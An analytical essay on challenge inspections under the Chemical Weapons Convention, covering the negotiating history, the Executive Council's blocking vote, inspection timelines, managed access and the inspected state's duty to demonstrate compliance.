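# Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspected state's duty to demonstrate compliance

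## The chemical weapons treaty and how inspection on suspicion entered it

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans its members, called States Parties, from making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they already have. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries it out.

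Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared, and involve no accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also allows any State Party that suspects another of a breach to demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. It must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

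Governments argued for the better part of a decade over the right to request a challenge inspection before writing it into the treaty, but no State Party has ever used it. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, recalls in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that in 1992 some people close to the negotiations talked of at least three or four requests a year in the early years. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the treaty's first two years, inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by mid-June 1999, and none was a challenge inspection.

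### What the treaty bans, and why a breach is hard to see

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but left states free to build and store it. About 40 states joined with reservations, typically keeping a right to retaliate in kind. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the negotiations written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, recounts this history. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons outright but provided for almost no inspections. The United States and Britain held that chemical weapons needed stricter treatment because armies had found them useful, so a hidden stock might be worth having. Bernauer doubts that this is the full explanation, since the weapons' military value also made armies reluctant to give them up.

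Many substances used in chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so the negotiators of the new ban, meeting at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. The Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 10 August, classifies a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The final treaty kept this approach, so the name of a chemical is often not enough to determine whether a stock of it is legal.

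Chemical weapons and civilian chemicals can involve similar compounds and similar factories. Nerve agents came out of German research on pesticides. In the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc proposed banning commercial production of all methyl-phosphorus compounds because they are precursors of certain nerve agents. Western governments refused, arguing that a ban would interfere too much with peaceful industry. Bernauer records the Western argument that satellites would miss a violation because a weapons plant shares its features with an ordinary chemical plant. Also, only the two superpowers had adequate means of watching from outside, and they might not share what they saw.

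Inspectors therefore have to enter the site. They can identify a chemical there and measure its quantity, but its purpose is harder to observe, and the state that controls the site usually knows it best. This is probably the strongest reason for asking an accused state to explain itself as well as admit inspectors. Lawyers would divide that demand into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence does not convince. A treaty can place the first on an accused state without the second.

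### Who finds the facts and who judges them

The Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's highest organ, includes all States Parties. It can restrict the rights of a member that fails to correct a breach, recommend collective measures against it, and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly or Security Council. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, handles day-to-day oversight. It considers doubts about compliance and asks states to correct problems by a set date. It can also stop a challenge inspection before it starts, but only by a large majority.

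The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors, led by the Director-General. In a challenge inspection, the Director-General checks that the request contains the required information, chooses the team and turns the accusation into a mandate for the team. The team then reports the facts and assesses how much access and cooperation it received, but does not rule on whether the state is guilty.

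In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019), who advised in the negotiations and then worked in the Secretariat for 13 years, finds the treaty rather vague about who judges compliance. Some negotiators insisted that each state would judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers that the Council has the power, mainly because it decides by majority vote and because Article IX requires it to review the final inspection report and address whether any breach has occurred. That seems right for challenge inspections, but a government that disagrees with the Council can still hold to its own view, and the drafting history suggests that some governments always intended to do so.

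### Routine, challenge and alleged-use inspections

Routine inspections depend on declarations. Each State Party lists its old weapons, its former weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle chemicals of concern, and inspectors check the lists against what they find. But a government that wants to cheat will do it at a site it has not declared. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, makes this point in Thakur and Haru's volume and concludes that the challenge inspection matters chiefly as a deterrent. If inspectors can go anywhere, a hidden plant is riskier. Asada adds that challenge inspections can also reassure, since one that finds nothing wrong could clear a state under suspicion.

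Investigations of alleged use begin with a reported attack, so inspectors mainly try to determine whether anyone used chemical weapons at a particular place. These investigations overlap legally with challenge inspections, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a challenge request to concern alleged use. In that case, inspectors follow Part XI of the Verification Annex, the treaty's appendix of inspection rules. When a request concerns any other suspected breach, such as a secret stockpile, they follow Part X.

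### From the American draft of 1984 to the text of 1992

Drafting records are good evidence of what governments asked for and what they accepted. They cannot show whether the agreed rules work, because no challenge inspection has yet taken place.

Before 1984 the two blocs disagreed sharply about inspection. A draft that the Soviet Union and its allies presented in 1972 contained no specific international checks beyond consultation and, as a last resort, recourse to the UN Security Council. By 1979 Moscow and Washington agreed that inspections on request might be possible, but in the Soviet bloc's view the requested state could always refuse. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspection of the destruction of declared stocks, but it still offered no compulsory inspections on suspicion.

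On 18 April 1984 US Vice-President George Bush presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva. Its best-known demand, inspection anytime, anywhere, without the right of refusal, became a slogan. Smithson writes that this demand shocked other governments because arms control monitoring had until then relied solely on satellites and other national means. That slightly overstates the case, since West Germany had accepted on-site checks on its armaments, including chemical weapons, since 1956. But the superpowers had not yet allowed each other even routine on-site inspections.

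The draft was also narrower than the slogan suggested. As Bernauer describes it, the duty to admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice covered government and military facilities. States could refuse inspections elsewhere because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects private premises from unreasonable searches. An accusing state also needed a fact-finding panel of five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to initiate the inspection. Critics noted that a country with a large private chemical industry would expose less of it than a country where the state owned the whole industry. In April 1986 the United States extended the rule to private firms that supplied goods or services to the government. The Soviet Union wanted it to cover every private installation, including plants that American companies owned abroad.

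Soviet commentary of the time called the American draft a device for making agreement impossible. The draft's text is not enough to prove or disprove this, but the United States risked little by demanding inspection on suspicion as long as Moscow was certain to reject it.

In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise on challenge inspections, which Bernauer considers an important step toward consensus. A larger change came on 6 August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his delegation would now work to make challenge inspections legally binding, with no right of refusal. The Conference on Disarmament's *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987), the French-language record of that day, records the commitment unambiguously. The Christian Science Monitor's *ARMS CONTROL. New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and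 arms in space*, published the next day, described the earlier Soviet refusal to accept such inspections as one of the chief obstacles to a treaty.

Shevardnadze presented the decision as proof that his government was serious about verification, and invited the other delegations to see Soviet chemical weapons at the Shikhany military site. In the same passage, he also applied pressure by attacking those who drafted a ban while filling new chemical munitions, a description that could only mean the United States.

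Both superpowers nominally favoured challenge inspections, and in 1989 they worked out detailed procedures together. The American representative called their positions "identical". Yet the full conference, where many other states had a say, made no significant progress on challenge inspections that year. The 1989 draft inspection rules already provided for some protection of sensitive areas from inspectors, but what should happen after an inspection was still undecided.

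The delegations also discussed a milder way of reaching undeclared sites. West Germany proposed that the future inspectorate make spot checks in the chemical industry on its own initiative, picking plants at random from national registers. Britain made a proposal with a similar aim. Because such checks would have carried no accusation, a government could have received one without embarrassment. The talks on them were inconclusive. Under the treaty, suspicious undeclared sites are mostly left to challenge inspection, which requires one state to accuse another.

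The United States then backed away from its own demand, because once Moscow had accepted it, American secrets would be open to inspection too. In 1991 Washington joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing that the inspected state have far more control over what inspectors could reach. Britain did much to make this workable. British officials had rehearsed inspections at their own military sites, and they used that experience to develop managed access, in which negotiated limits on what inspectors see protect unrelated secrets while still allowing inspectors to address the suspicion.

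Comparing drafts places the final bargain between August 1991 and June 1992. De Guttry (1991), in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, examined the 27 August 1991 version of the "rolling text", the running draft in which delegations bracketed disputed passages. The Executive Council was still unsettled. Proposals for its size ran from 15 to 35 members. The Soviet Union strongly preferred decisions by consensus, which would have let a single member block action, while Western states wanted majority votes. In the Conference on Disarmament's draft of 22 June 1992, the Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, and stopping a challenge inspection requires three-quarters.

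That June draft also has the inspected state's duty to demonstrate compliance in exactly the words of the final treaty. The differences in the surrounding paragraphs are small. The final text has "on-site challenge inspection" where the draft has only "challenge inspection", and it lets a state protect confidential "information and data" where the draft has "information". A paragraph on offering inspectors an alternative to full access moved further down the article. None of these changes alters anyone's obligations, so Article IX was settled in substance by 22 June 1992. The detailed limits on access are in Part X of the Verification Annex, and the wording of Article IX doesn't show whether negotiators kept adjusting them.

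The Convention's rules on challenge inspections are stronger than the American draft of 1984 in some ways and weaker in others. They no longer exempt private sites, and an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Council stops it, whereas the draft needed a panel to start one. But they also give the inspected state the right to shield sensitive installations and to propose something short of full access. The duty to demonstrate compliance appears in the same paragraph as the right to shield, and can naturally be read as what the state owes in return for that right. If it withholds access, it has to answer the suspicion some other way. The texts fit that reading, though they do not show which delegation asked for the pairing or what it expected to gain.

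The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. By 15 April 1997, two weeks before it took effect, 162 states had signed and 74 had ratified, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1997).

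## Requesting a challenge inspection and the Executive Council's power to stop it

A State Party can trigger a challenge inspection without co-sponsors, and Asada points out that the treaty does not limit how many inspections a state may request or have to accept. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, notes that the Technical Secretariat cannot start one by itself. Part X of the Verification Annex contains the working rules for Article IX, with times specified to the hour and distances to the metre. The US government reproduces it on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

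### What a request must contain

The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the state to be inspected, the inspectors' point of entry and the observer it wants to send with them, and give the size and type of the site. It must also identify the provisions that the other state may be breaking, describe the suspected breach and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

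The requesting state can leave the exact location out of its initial request. It must provide the location, if possible with a site diagram and coordinates to the nearest second, in time for the Director-General to pass it to the inspected state 12 hours before the team arrives. The delay is useful because all 41 governments on the Council receive the request, and the inspected state may be one of them. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, summarises a Washington workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed a hypothetical case. They thought it unrealistic to expect the request to stay secret from the accused state, and advised leaving the site's name and location out of it. Because a state that is making chemical weapons already knows where it is making them, this preserves only some of the surprise.

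Article IX requires only a "concern" and sets no standard of evidence. The workshop's participants concluded that a request could rest on evidence far short of conclusive proof and that the requesting state could keep its sources secret. The Director-General helps the requesting state fill any gaps in the request but is not instructed to judge whether the suspicion is well founded. States must refrain from "unfounded" requests, but Article IX does not define the term.

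A vague request can still weaken an inspection, because the Director-General's mandate to the team must conform to it. Tucker warns that inspectors with a vague mandate may be unable to settle the concern however much the inspected state cooperates. But governments are reluctant to show intelligence to the whole Council, because members pass what they learn to their capitals and it is likely to leak. The experts therefore expected a requesting state to rely on press reports and other open sources in the request, and to give the inspectors more sensitive details privately, perhaps through its observer.

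The requesting state does not have to consult the accused state first. Article IX says states "should, whenever possible" try to resolve their doubts through consultation, but this does not affect their right to request a challenge inspection. The workshop's participants contrasted this "should" with the binding "shall" of the preceding paragraph, which requires states to consult on treaty matters generally. Their reading seems sound, though China and the Non-Aligned Movement have argued that challenge inspection should be a last resort.

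Consultation can be risky when the suspicion is serious, because a clarification request gives the questioned state ten days to answer, and a guilty government could use that time to clear the site. But many governments would take a challenge inspection without prior talks as an insult. The experts recommended private consultation for minor doubts and an immediate challenge inspection for something as grave as weapons production.

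### The vote to stop an inspection

The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. Weak evidence is not a listed ground, though a member could presumably argue that a request without any evidence is frivolous.

The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. The threshold stays at 31 however many members are excluded, abstain or are absent.

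| Which of the two parties sit on the Council | Members who may vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members who can let it proceed by opposing, abstaining or staying away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |

Stopping an inspection takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it. The requesting and accused states cannot vote, and any seats they hold count toward the 11. In practice this exclusion hurts only the accused state, because the requesting state would never have voted to stop its own request. The two-thirds majority that Trapp gives as the Council's usual rule would require only 28 votes.

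The 12-hour deadline makes a blocking vote harder still. According to Tucker, many Council representatives worked from Brussels rather than The Hague in 2002, and it was unclear whether they could reach the meeting and get instructions from their capitals in time. If the Council fails to meet by the deadline, the inspection goes ahead. The Council's deliberations may not delay preparations for the inspection.

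Asada calls this a "red light" formula and expects members to debate whether the request is frivolous or abusive, without the requesting state having to prove its suspicion to them. Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically, and Tucker's workshop considered a successful blocking vote extremely unlikely. The Council has never held such a vote, so these are predictions, but the voting rule strongly supports them. With both parties excluded, opponents of an inspection would need almost four-fifths of the members still entitled to vote.

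### Inspections that need a vote in favour

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, has the opposite rule. Under the text in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), published by CTBTO, the commission preparing for the treaty's operation, an on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from the 51-member Executive Council. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may join the discussion but cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, 20 of the other 49 members can prevent an inspection by opposing it, abstaining or staying away. If neither does, 22 of the 51 members can prevent it.

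The difference matters most when many governments do not want to take sides. Suppose that 39 members of the OPCW's Council may vote on a request, and that 15 favour the inspection, ten oppose it and 14 abstain. The inspection proceeds, because its opponents are 21 votes short of the number needed to stop it. If the inspection needed the support of a majority of the Council, it would fail on the same votes.

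If inspections start by default, some will result from unfounded or malicious requests, causing the inspected state disruption and embarrassment and putting its secrets at some risk. Requiring the Council's approval will prevent some justified inspections, because members are allied with the accused state, fear a request against themselves or cannot tell who is right. A violation may then continue, and other governments may conclude that enough allies on the Council would protect them too.

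Requiring approval is probably less risky under the test ban treaty, because its Council would have shared evidence to consider. Its International Monitoring System includes seismic and radionuclide stations, and a request must rest on data from that system, on technical information that states have lawfully collected themselves, or on both. The accused state has 72 hours to explain the event, and the Council has 96 hours to decide.

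The chemical treaty has no comparable network. The OPCW's Council would have 12 hours to decide, perhaps with only the intelligence that the requesting state was willing to release. If a majority had to vote for an inspection on that basis, many justified requests would probably fail.

The test ban treaty reverses its voting rule once an inspection is under way. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it. This arrangement is also untested, because the treaty will not enter into force until all the states listed in one of its annexes have ratified it.

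The OPCW's Council gave up its power to stop inspections in one case, its 2013 decision on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. It told the Secretariat to inspect any further site that a State Party identified as part of the Syrian programme. The Director-General could decline if an inspection seemed unwarranted, and consultations could settle the matter, but the Council could not intervene. Trapp observes that this arrangement went well beyond the normal challenge procedure and that no state ever used it.

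### The timetable at an undeclared site

Part X counts time from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry. The team must get there in "the minimum time possible" but has no fixed deadline, whereas the test ban treaty allows six days from the request. The OPCW has no aircraft, so the experts at Tucker's workshop favoured sending a small advance team on a commercial flight to begin talks while the remaining inspectors and the equipment followed.

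| Hours from arrival at the point of entry | What must have happened by then at an undeclared site |
| --- | --- |
| −12 | The Director-General has sent the inspected state the request and the site's location |
| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| 12 | The inspected state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The inspected state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
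| 36 | The inspected state has brought the team to the site |
| 108 | Up to 72 more hours of perimeter talks have ended, and the team can enter |
| 192 | The inspection has ended after at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |

Much of the delay before entry allows time to settle the perimeter. The requesting state's perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If it breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it. The inspected state may propose an alternative perimeter, which must contain the whole of the requested one and should stay close to it. Part X lists three ways to keep it close, of which the state should use at least two: enclosing an area not significantly larger, keeping a short and uniform distance between the two perimeters, or leaving part of the requested perimeter visible from the alternative.

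An innocent state might want a wider perimeter to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building while they wait outside, but a guilty state might also want one because a larger site has more places to hide things. The inspectors have little leverage in these talks because the alternative perimeter becomes final if the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site. But the inspected state must still provide access within the requested perimeter by hour 108, so it cannot use the dispute to keep inspectors out of the original site. The inspectors may also use location-finding equipment to check that the inspected state has brought them to the right place.

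Part X requires access "as soon as possible" and no later than hour 108. An uncooperative state can probably use all of that time. In the workshop's invented case, inspectors reached the site 33 hours after the advance team's arrival, with the perimeter already agreed, yet the government kept them outside until hour 108. Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense considers the full period an absolute right, and that others dispute this. The words "as soon as possible" count against the Department's reading, but inspectors cannot force earlier entry and can only record the delay when they assess the state's cooperation.

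The inspected state has up to 120 hours to prepare, including the notice period. Asada cites arms control specialists who believe that modern equipment could still find traces of chemical agents in reaction vessels after extensive cleaning. Five days' warning may therefore do little to help a state hide production, provided that the inspectors get to the vessels. The warning is a bigger problem if the evidence consists of documents or a few munitions.

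Before the team enters, the inspected state gives it a safety and logistics briefing and a scale map or sketch of the site. The state may also point out areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The team then writes an initial inspection plan listing the places it wants to see, and the two sides negotiate the limits on access under the managed access rules.

Inspectors gain access sooner at sites that a state has already declared. If the requested perimeter matches the declared one or lies within it, the declared perimeter is final without negotiation, and the state must bring the team there within 24 hours of its arrival. At declared weapons stores, former weapons factories and industrial plants, the briefing and the discussion of the plan may then take no more than three hours, so the team enters within 27 hours of arrival. At declared sites for developing chemical weapons,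 the two sides have 12 hours to negotiate, so access begins within 36 hours of arrival.

The definition of a declared facility in Part X excludes the general organic chemical plants that states declare under a separate part of the Annex, so the shortcuts on perimeter and transport do not apply to them. By the treaty's first review conference in 2003, according to Mathews, 63 States Parties had declared more than 4,000 such plants that were open to routine inspection. The Secretariat considered some of them highly relevant to the Convention because they made chemicals structurally related to warfare agents and had flexible production equipment.

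### Watching the exits

With so much warning, the inspected state could move the evidence, so Part X provides for exit monitoring. By hour 12, the inspected state must begin recording all vehicles that leave the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, or use chemical detection equipment that the team supplies. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring and log and film the traffic. They may also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for further exits.

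Inspectors may also examine departing vehicles. The inspected state can restrict what they see inside, but must then make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the suspected breach.

These rules allow a long delay before independent monitoring begins. For the first 24 hours after the notice, nobody has to record anything. For up to 24 hours more, the inspected state may be the only one keeping records. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", and Asada considers it meaningless if the state intends to hide a breach. A cooperative state can shorten the delay by letting members of the advance team watch the exits soon after they arrive, but it is not obliged to.

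Independent monitoring also has gaps. Inspectors have no right to search people or personal passenger cars leaving the site, or anyone or anything entering it, so an employee could drive out with incriminating documents. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could check only some of them. They concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Exit monitoring is more likely to catch bulk chemicals than papers or small samples.

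As soon as they reach the perimeter, the inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. Asada thinks this could be particularly useful, because it is difficult to produce chemical weapons without releasing telltale substances. The inspectors do not need access to the buildings for this sampling, so they can do it while they wait, which makes up for part of the delay.

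### The check on abuse

Because the threshold for stopping an inspection is high, an abusive request could easily get through, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds a check afterwards. When the Council reviews the inspectors' final report, it also considers whether the request was within the treaty's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether that state should bear any of the inspection's costs, but it does not have to charge the state.

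According to Tucker, a finding of abuse takes a two-thirds majority. Under the Council's usual rule that would be 28 votes, three fewer than are needed to stop an inspection. The Council could therefore condemn a request after lacking the votes to block it. The requesting and inspected states may both take part in this review, and Article IX does not repeat the rule that excludes them from the earlier decision on whether to stop the inspection.

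The test ban treaty lists tougher penalties than Article IX does. If the treaty's Executive Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it may make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend that state's right to request inspections for a time, or suspend its right to serve on the Council. Article IX mentions only costs, though it also gives the OPCW's Council a general power to take "appropriate measures to redress the situation".

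Heavier penalties would deter some malicious requests, but they could also deter honest ones, because an accused state can easily present an inconclusive inspection as an abusive one. In the workshop's invented case, the accused state's deputy foreign minister did this, demanding compensation for lost profits and punitive damages because the inspectors had found no credible evidence of a breach. The experts thought even a well-run inspection was unlikely to find conclusive proof. They advised the requesting state to say from the outset that it wanted to clarify a concern and did not expect to catch a violator in the act.

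## The inspected state's duty to demonstrate compliance, and managed access

The duty to demonstrate compliance comes from paragraph 11 of Article IX, as published in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Subparagraph (a) gives the inspected state "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance" and, to that end, to let the inspectors carry out their mandate. Subparagraph (b) requires it to provide access within the requested site, solely to establish facts relevant to the suspected non-compliance. Subparagraph (c) lets it protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the Convention.

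Paragraph 20 addresses cases where protecting secrets conflicts with demonstrating compliance. A state that proposes less than full access must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. Part X of the Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, applies the same standard to particular obstacles. The US government notes in the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production* that the annexes have the same legal force as the articles.

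| Provision | When it applies | What the state must make every reasonable effort to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article IX, paragraph 11(a) | Throughout the inspection | Demonstrate its compliance with the Convention |
| Article IX, paragraph 20 | The state proposes an alternative to full access | Agree with the inspectors on how to establish the facts |
| Part X, paragraph 29 | Inspectors cannot fully examine a vehicle leaving the site | Show that the vehicle's use has nothing to do with the suspicion |
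| Part X, paragraph 42 | The state gives less than full access to places, activities or information | Provide other means of clarifying the suspicion |
| Part X, paragraph 49 | The state shields an object, building, container or vehicle, or limits access to it | Show that its use has nothing to do with the suspicion |
| Part X, paragraph 52 | The state limits access to unrelated areas at a declared site for developing chemical weapons | Show that the use of those areas has nothing to do with the suspicion |

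The general duty covers compliance with the whole Convention, while the rules in Part X cover only the suspicion in the request. The narrower scope probably applies in practice, because inspectors may establish only facts relevant to that suspicion. A state accused of making nerve agent at one factory does not have to prove that it has no chemical weapons anywhere, which would be impossible.

In a challenge inspection, the inspected state must make an effort to demonstrate its compliance, but the rules set no standard for what counts as a sufficient demonstration. Other provisions in the same rules require specific results. The inspected state must admit inspectors by hour 108, and a state that receives a clarification request must supply information "sufficient to answer the doubt" and explain how it resolves the matter.

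### What a state may shield

Under managed access, the inspected state must let the team inside the requested perimeter, but the two sides negotiate how much inspectors may see and do in each place. They also negotiate sampling, the tasks the state's own staff will perform and the information the state will supply. The state may propose ways to protect secrets at any stage, and the inspectors must consider these proposals but need not accept them.

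The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive procedures they find acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only as they think necessary. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation unless the state expressly asks them to, and they may not keep anything they collect that turns out to be irrelevant.

Paragraph 48 of Part X gives seven examples of protective measures. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, log off computers and switch off instruments that display data. It may also shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including electronic systems. When the suspicion concerns production, these measures probably hide little useful evidence, because inspectors can still see the size of a room, its pipework and its ventilation. They hide much more when the evidence would be on paper or on a computer, as it might be for a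 secret research programme.

The state may also limit the chemical analysis of samples, because a full analysis could reveal a company's manufacturing process. Paragraph 48 allows the state to restrict the result to the presence or absence of chemicals in the treaty's three schedules, which are its lists for routine verification, and of their breakdown products. Blinding software can apply this limit by hiding all other results.

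This restriction leaves a gap because the treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose, so its ban covers more than the scheduled chemicals. Trapp points out that the ban extends even to chemicals that nobody has made yet. If the accusation concerns a new nerve agent outside the schedules, a negative result for the scheduled chemicals may be irrelevant. The state would then need to address the suspicion in another way.

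Random selective access limits the number of places that inspectors enter. The state asks them to choose a given number or percentage of the buildings, and it can apply the same method to the rooms and contents of a sensitive building. If inspectors choose n of N buildings at random, and k of the buildings contain evidence, their chance of entering at least one of those is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

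where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 buildings and five choices, the chance is 25% if one building contains evidence and about 60% if three do. Inspectors who have a good idea where to look will do better, since the choice of buildings is theirs. And because they have not had full access to the remaining buildings, paragraph 49 still requires the state to show that those buildings are innocent.

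In exceptional cases, the inspected state may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site. Fewer foreigners then see anything secret there, but the team's findings about those parts depend on very few witnesses.

The inspected state has more freedom to restrict the requesting state's observer. It should normally accept the observer but may refuse, and the final report must then record the refusal. An accepted observer may go to the perimeter, communicate with the requesting state's embassy and make recommendations to the inspectors. Inside the site, the observer sees only what the inspected state permits.

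Paragraph 41 of Part X sets the general standard for access. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or on searches and seizures. It may also take the measures necessary to protect national security. But it may not use either provision to conceal activities that the Convention prohibits.

The bar on concealment matters most when a state invokes national security. The ordinary right to shield, in paragraph 48, covers only what is unrelated to chemical weapons, so it never extends to evidence of a breach. The national security provision has no such restriction. A government could plausibly use it to protect lawful work related to chemical weapons, such as tests showing which agents get through its soldiers' masks, but the bar forbids using it to hide a weapons programme.

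Inspectors may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because they cannot know what is under a shroud until somebody lifts it. Part X provides no arbiter who could look first and decide whether the state may keep the item covered. Asada, in Thakur and Haru's volume, calls the effectiveness of the bar an open question. The bar is probably the weakest point in the managed access rules, since a government that is hiding weapons will also be willing to lie about its reasons.

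### How withholding access adds to the duty

The treaty compensates for this weakness by attaching a duty to each restriction on access. Suppose a state is accused of producing nerve agent in a hall where it actually keeps a secret radar. If the state opens the hall completely, it has little more to show there. If it covers the radar, it must show that the covered object is not chemical equipment, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors view the hall from the entrance. Part X mentions both methods and allows others.

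The more an inspected state restricts inspectors' access, the more evidence of compliance it has to provide by other means. If it keeps them out of a room, for example, it could offer samples from the ventilation outlet, delivery records or interviews with the staff.

Paragraph 13 of the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) allows states to take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance. In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2019) describes a balance between the disclosure needed for confidence in compliance and the protection of unrelated information, but adds that these aims do not necessarily conflict.

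Part X provides no way to measure whether the substitute evidence makes up for what the state withheld. Inspectors can ask the state to lift a shroud but cannot insist. The state also has to make only a reasonable effort, and a state with a real military secret may run out of things it can reasonably offer. It would then have done its duty, although the inspectors might still be in doubt.

### The inspection report and the Council's finding

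The inspectors send a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to their base. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It may identify confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want circulated outside the Secretariat. It may propose other changes, which the Secretariat should adopt wherever possible but may reject.

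The final report must give the inspection team's factual findings and assess the access and cooperation it received, including how far these enabled it to fulfil its mandate. This assessment is the main pressure on a state that shields too much from inspectors. Inspectors cannot force their way into an area, but they can report to every State Party that they were refused access and therefore could not settle the suspicion.

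The governments that read the report may not see all the evidence, because the report summarises the inspection in general terms and the Secretariat keeps the details in an appendix under safeguards. This protects the inspected state's secrets, but it could make it hard for other governments to judge whether the substitute evidence was good enough.

The Director-General sends the report to all States Parties, followed later by the requesting and inspected states' assessments of it. The Executive Council then reviews the report and addresses any concern about whether a breach has occurred. Trapp cites a commentary on Article IX by Thilo Marauhn, who argues that the inspectors and the Director-General must relate the facts to the particular suspicion without predetermining the Council's conclusion.

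According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the Conference determine that a violation had occurred, so the treaty requires the Council only to review the report and "address" concerns. This is consistent with Trapp's inference that the Council has the power to make such a finding. The Council may vote on whether a state broke the treaty, but Article IX does not clearly oblige it to decide.

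Article IX sets no special majority for a finding of breach, so the Council's usual requirement of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, presumably applies. Fourteen members could therefore prevent a finding by opposing it, abstaining or staying away. If the Council concludes that further action may be necessary, its measures can include recommendations to the Conference.

### Three readings of the duty

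How lawyers interpret the duty to demonstrate compliance matters when an inspection ends in doubt, for example when inspectors have found no chemical weapons but the state has kept one building closed and its explanation has satisfied only some governments.

On the harshest reading, the duty reverses the burden of proof, so a state that fails to demonstrate its compliance counts as a violator. The word "demonstrate" gives this reading some support, since it normally means showing that something is true. Paragraph 49 also requires the state to show that a shielded object is innocent, rather than requiring the inspectors to show that it is suspicious. A practical argument for this reading is that the state that controls the site usually knows best what is in the building.

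But no provision in Article IX or Part X presumes guilt if the inspected state fails to demonstrate compliance. The state must make an effort to do so, but the inspection's sole purpose under Article IX is to determine facts. The voting rules also put the burden of persuading the Council of a breach on the accusers. An inspection goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote to stop it, whereas a finding of breach needs 28 votes in favour. A suspicion is therefore enough to open a site to inspectors, but if the Council remains divided afterwards, it makes no finding against the accused state.

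The treaty does not make a closed building proof of guilt, but it does not forbid governments from inferring guilt from the state's conduct. As a defender of the reversed burden could point out, many governments might do so, since they are not courts.

A more moderate reading gives the inspected state only the burden of production. It must produce evidence, especially about whatever it has shielded, but it does not automatically lose if that evidence is unconvincing. This reading fits paragraphs 42 and 49 well. The courtroom analogy is weaker when the state produces nothing. A judge can decide the point against a party that offers no evidence, but inspectors can only record the failure and leave the consequences to the Council and individual governments.

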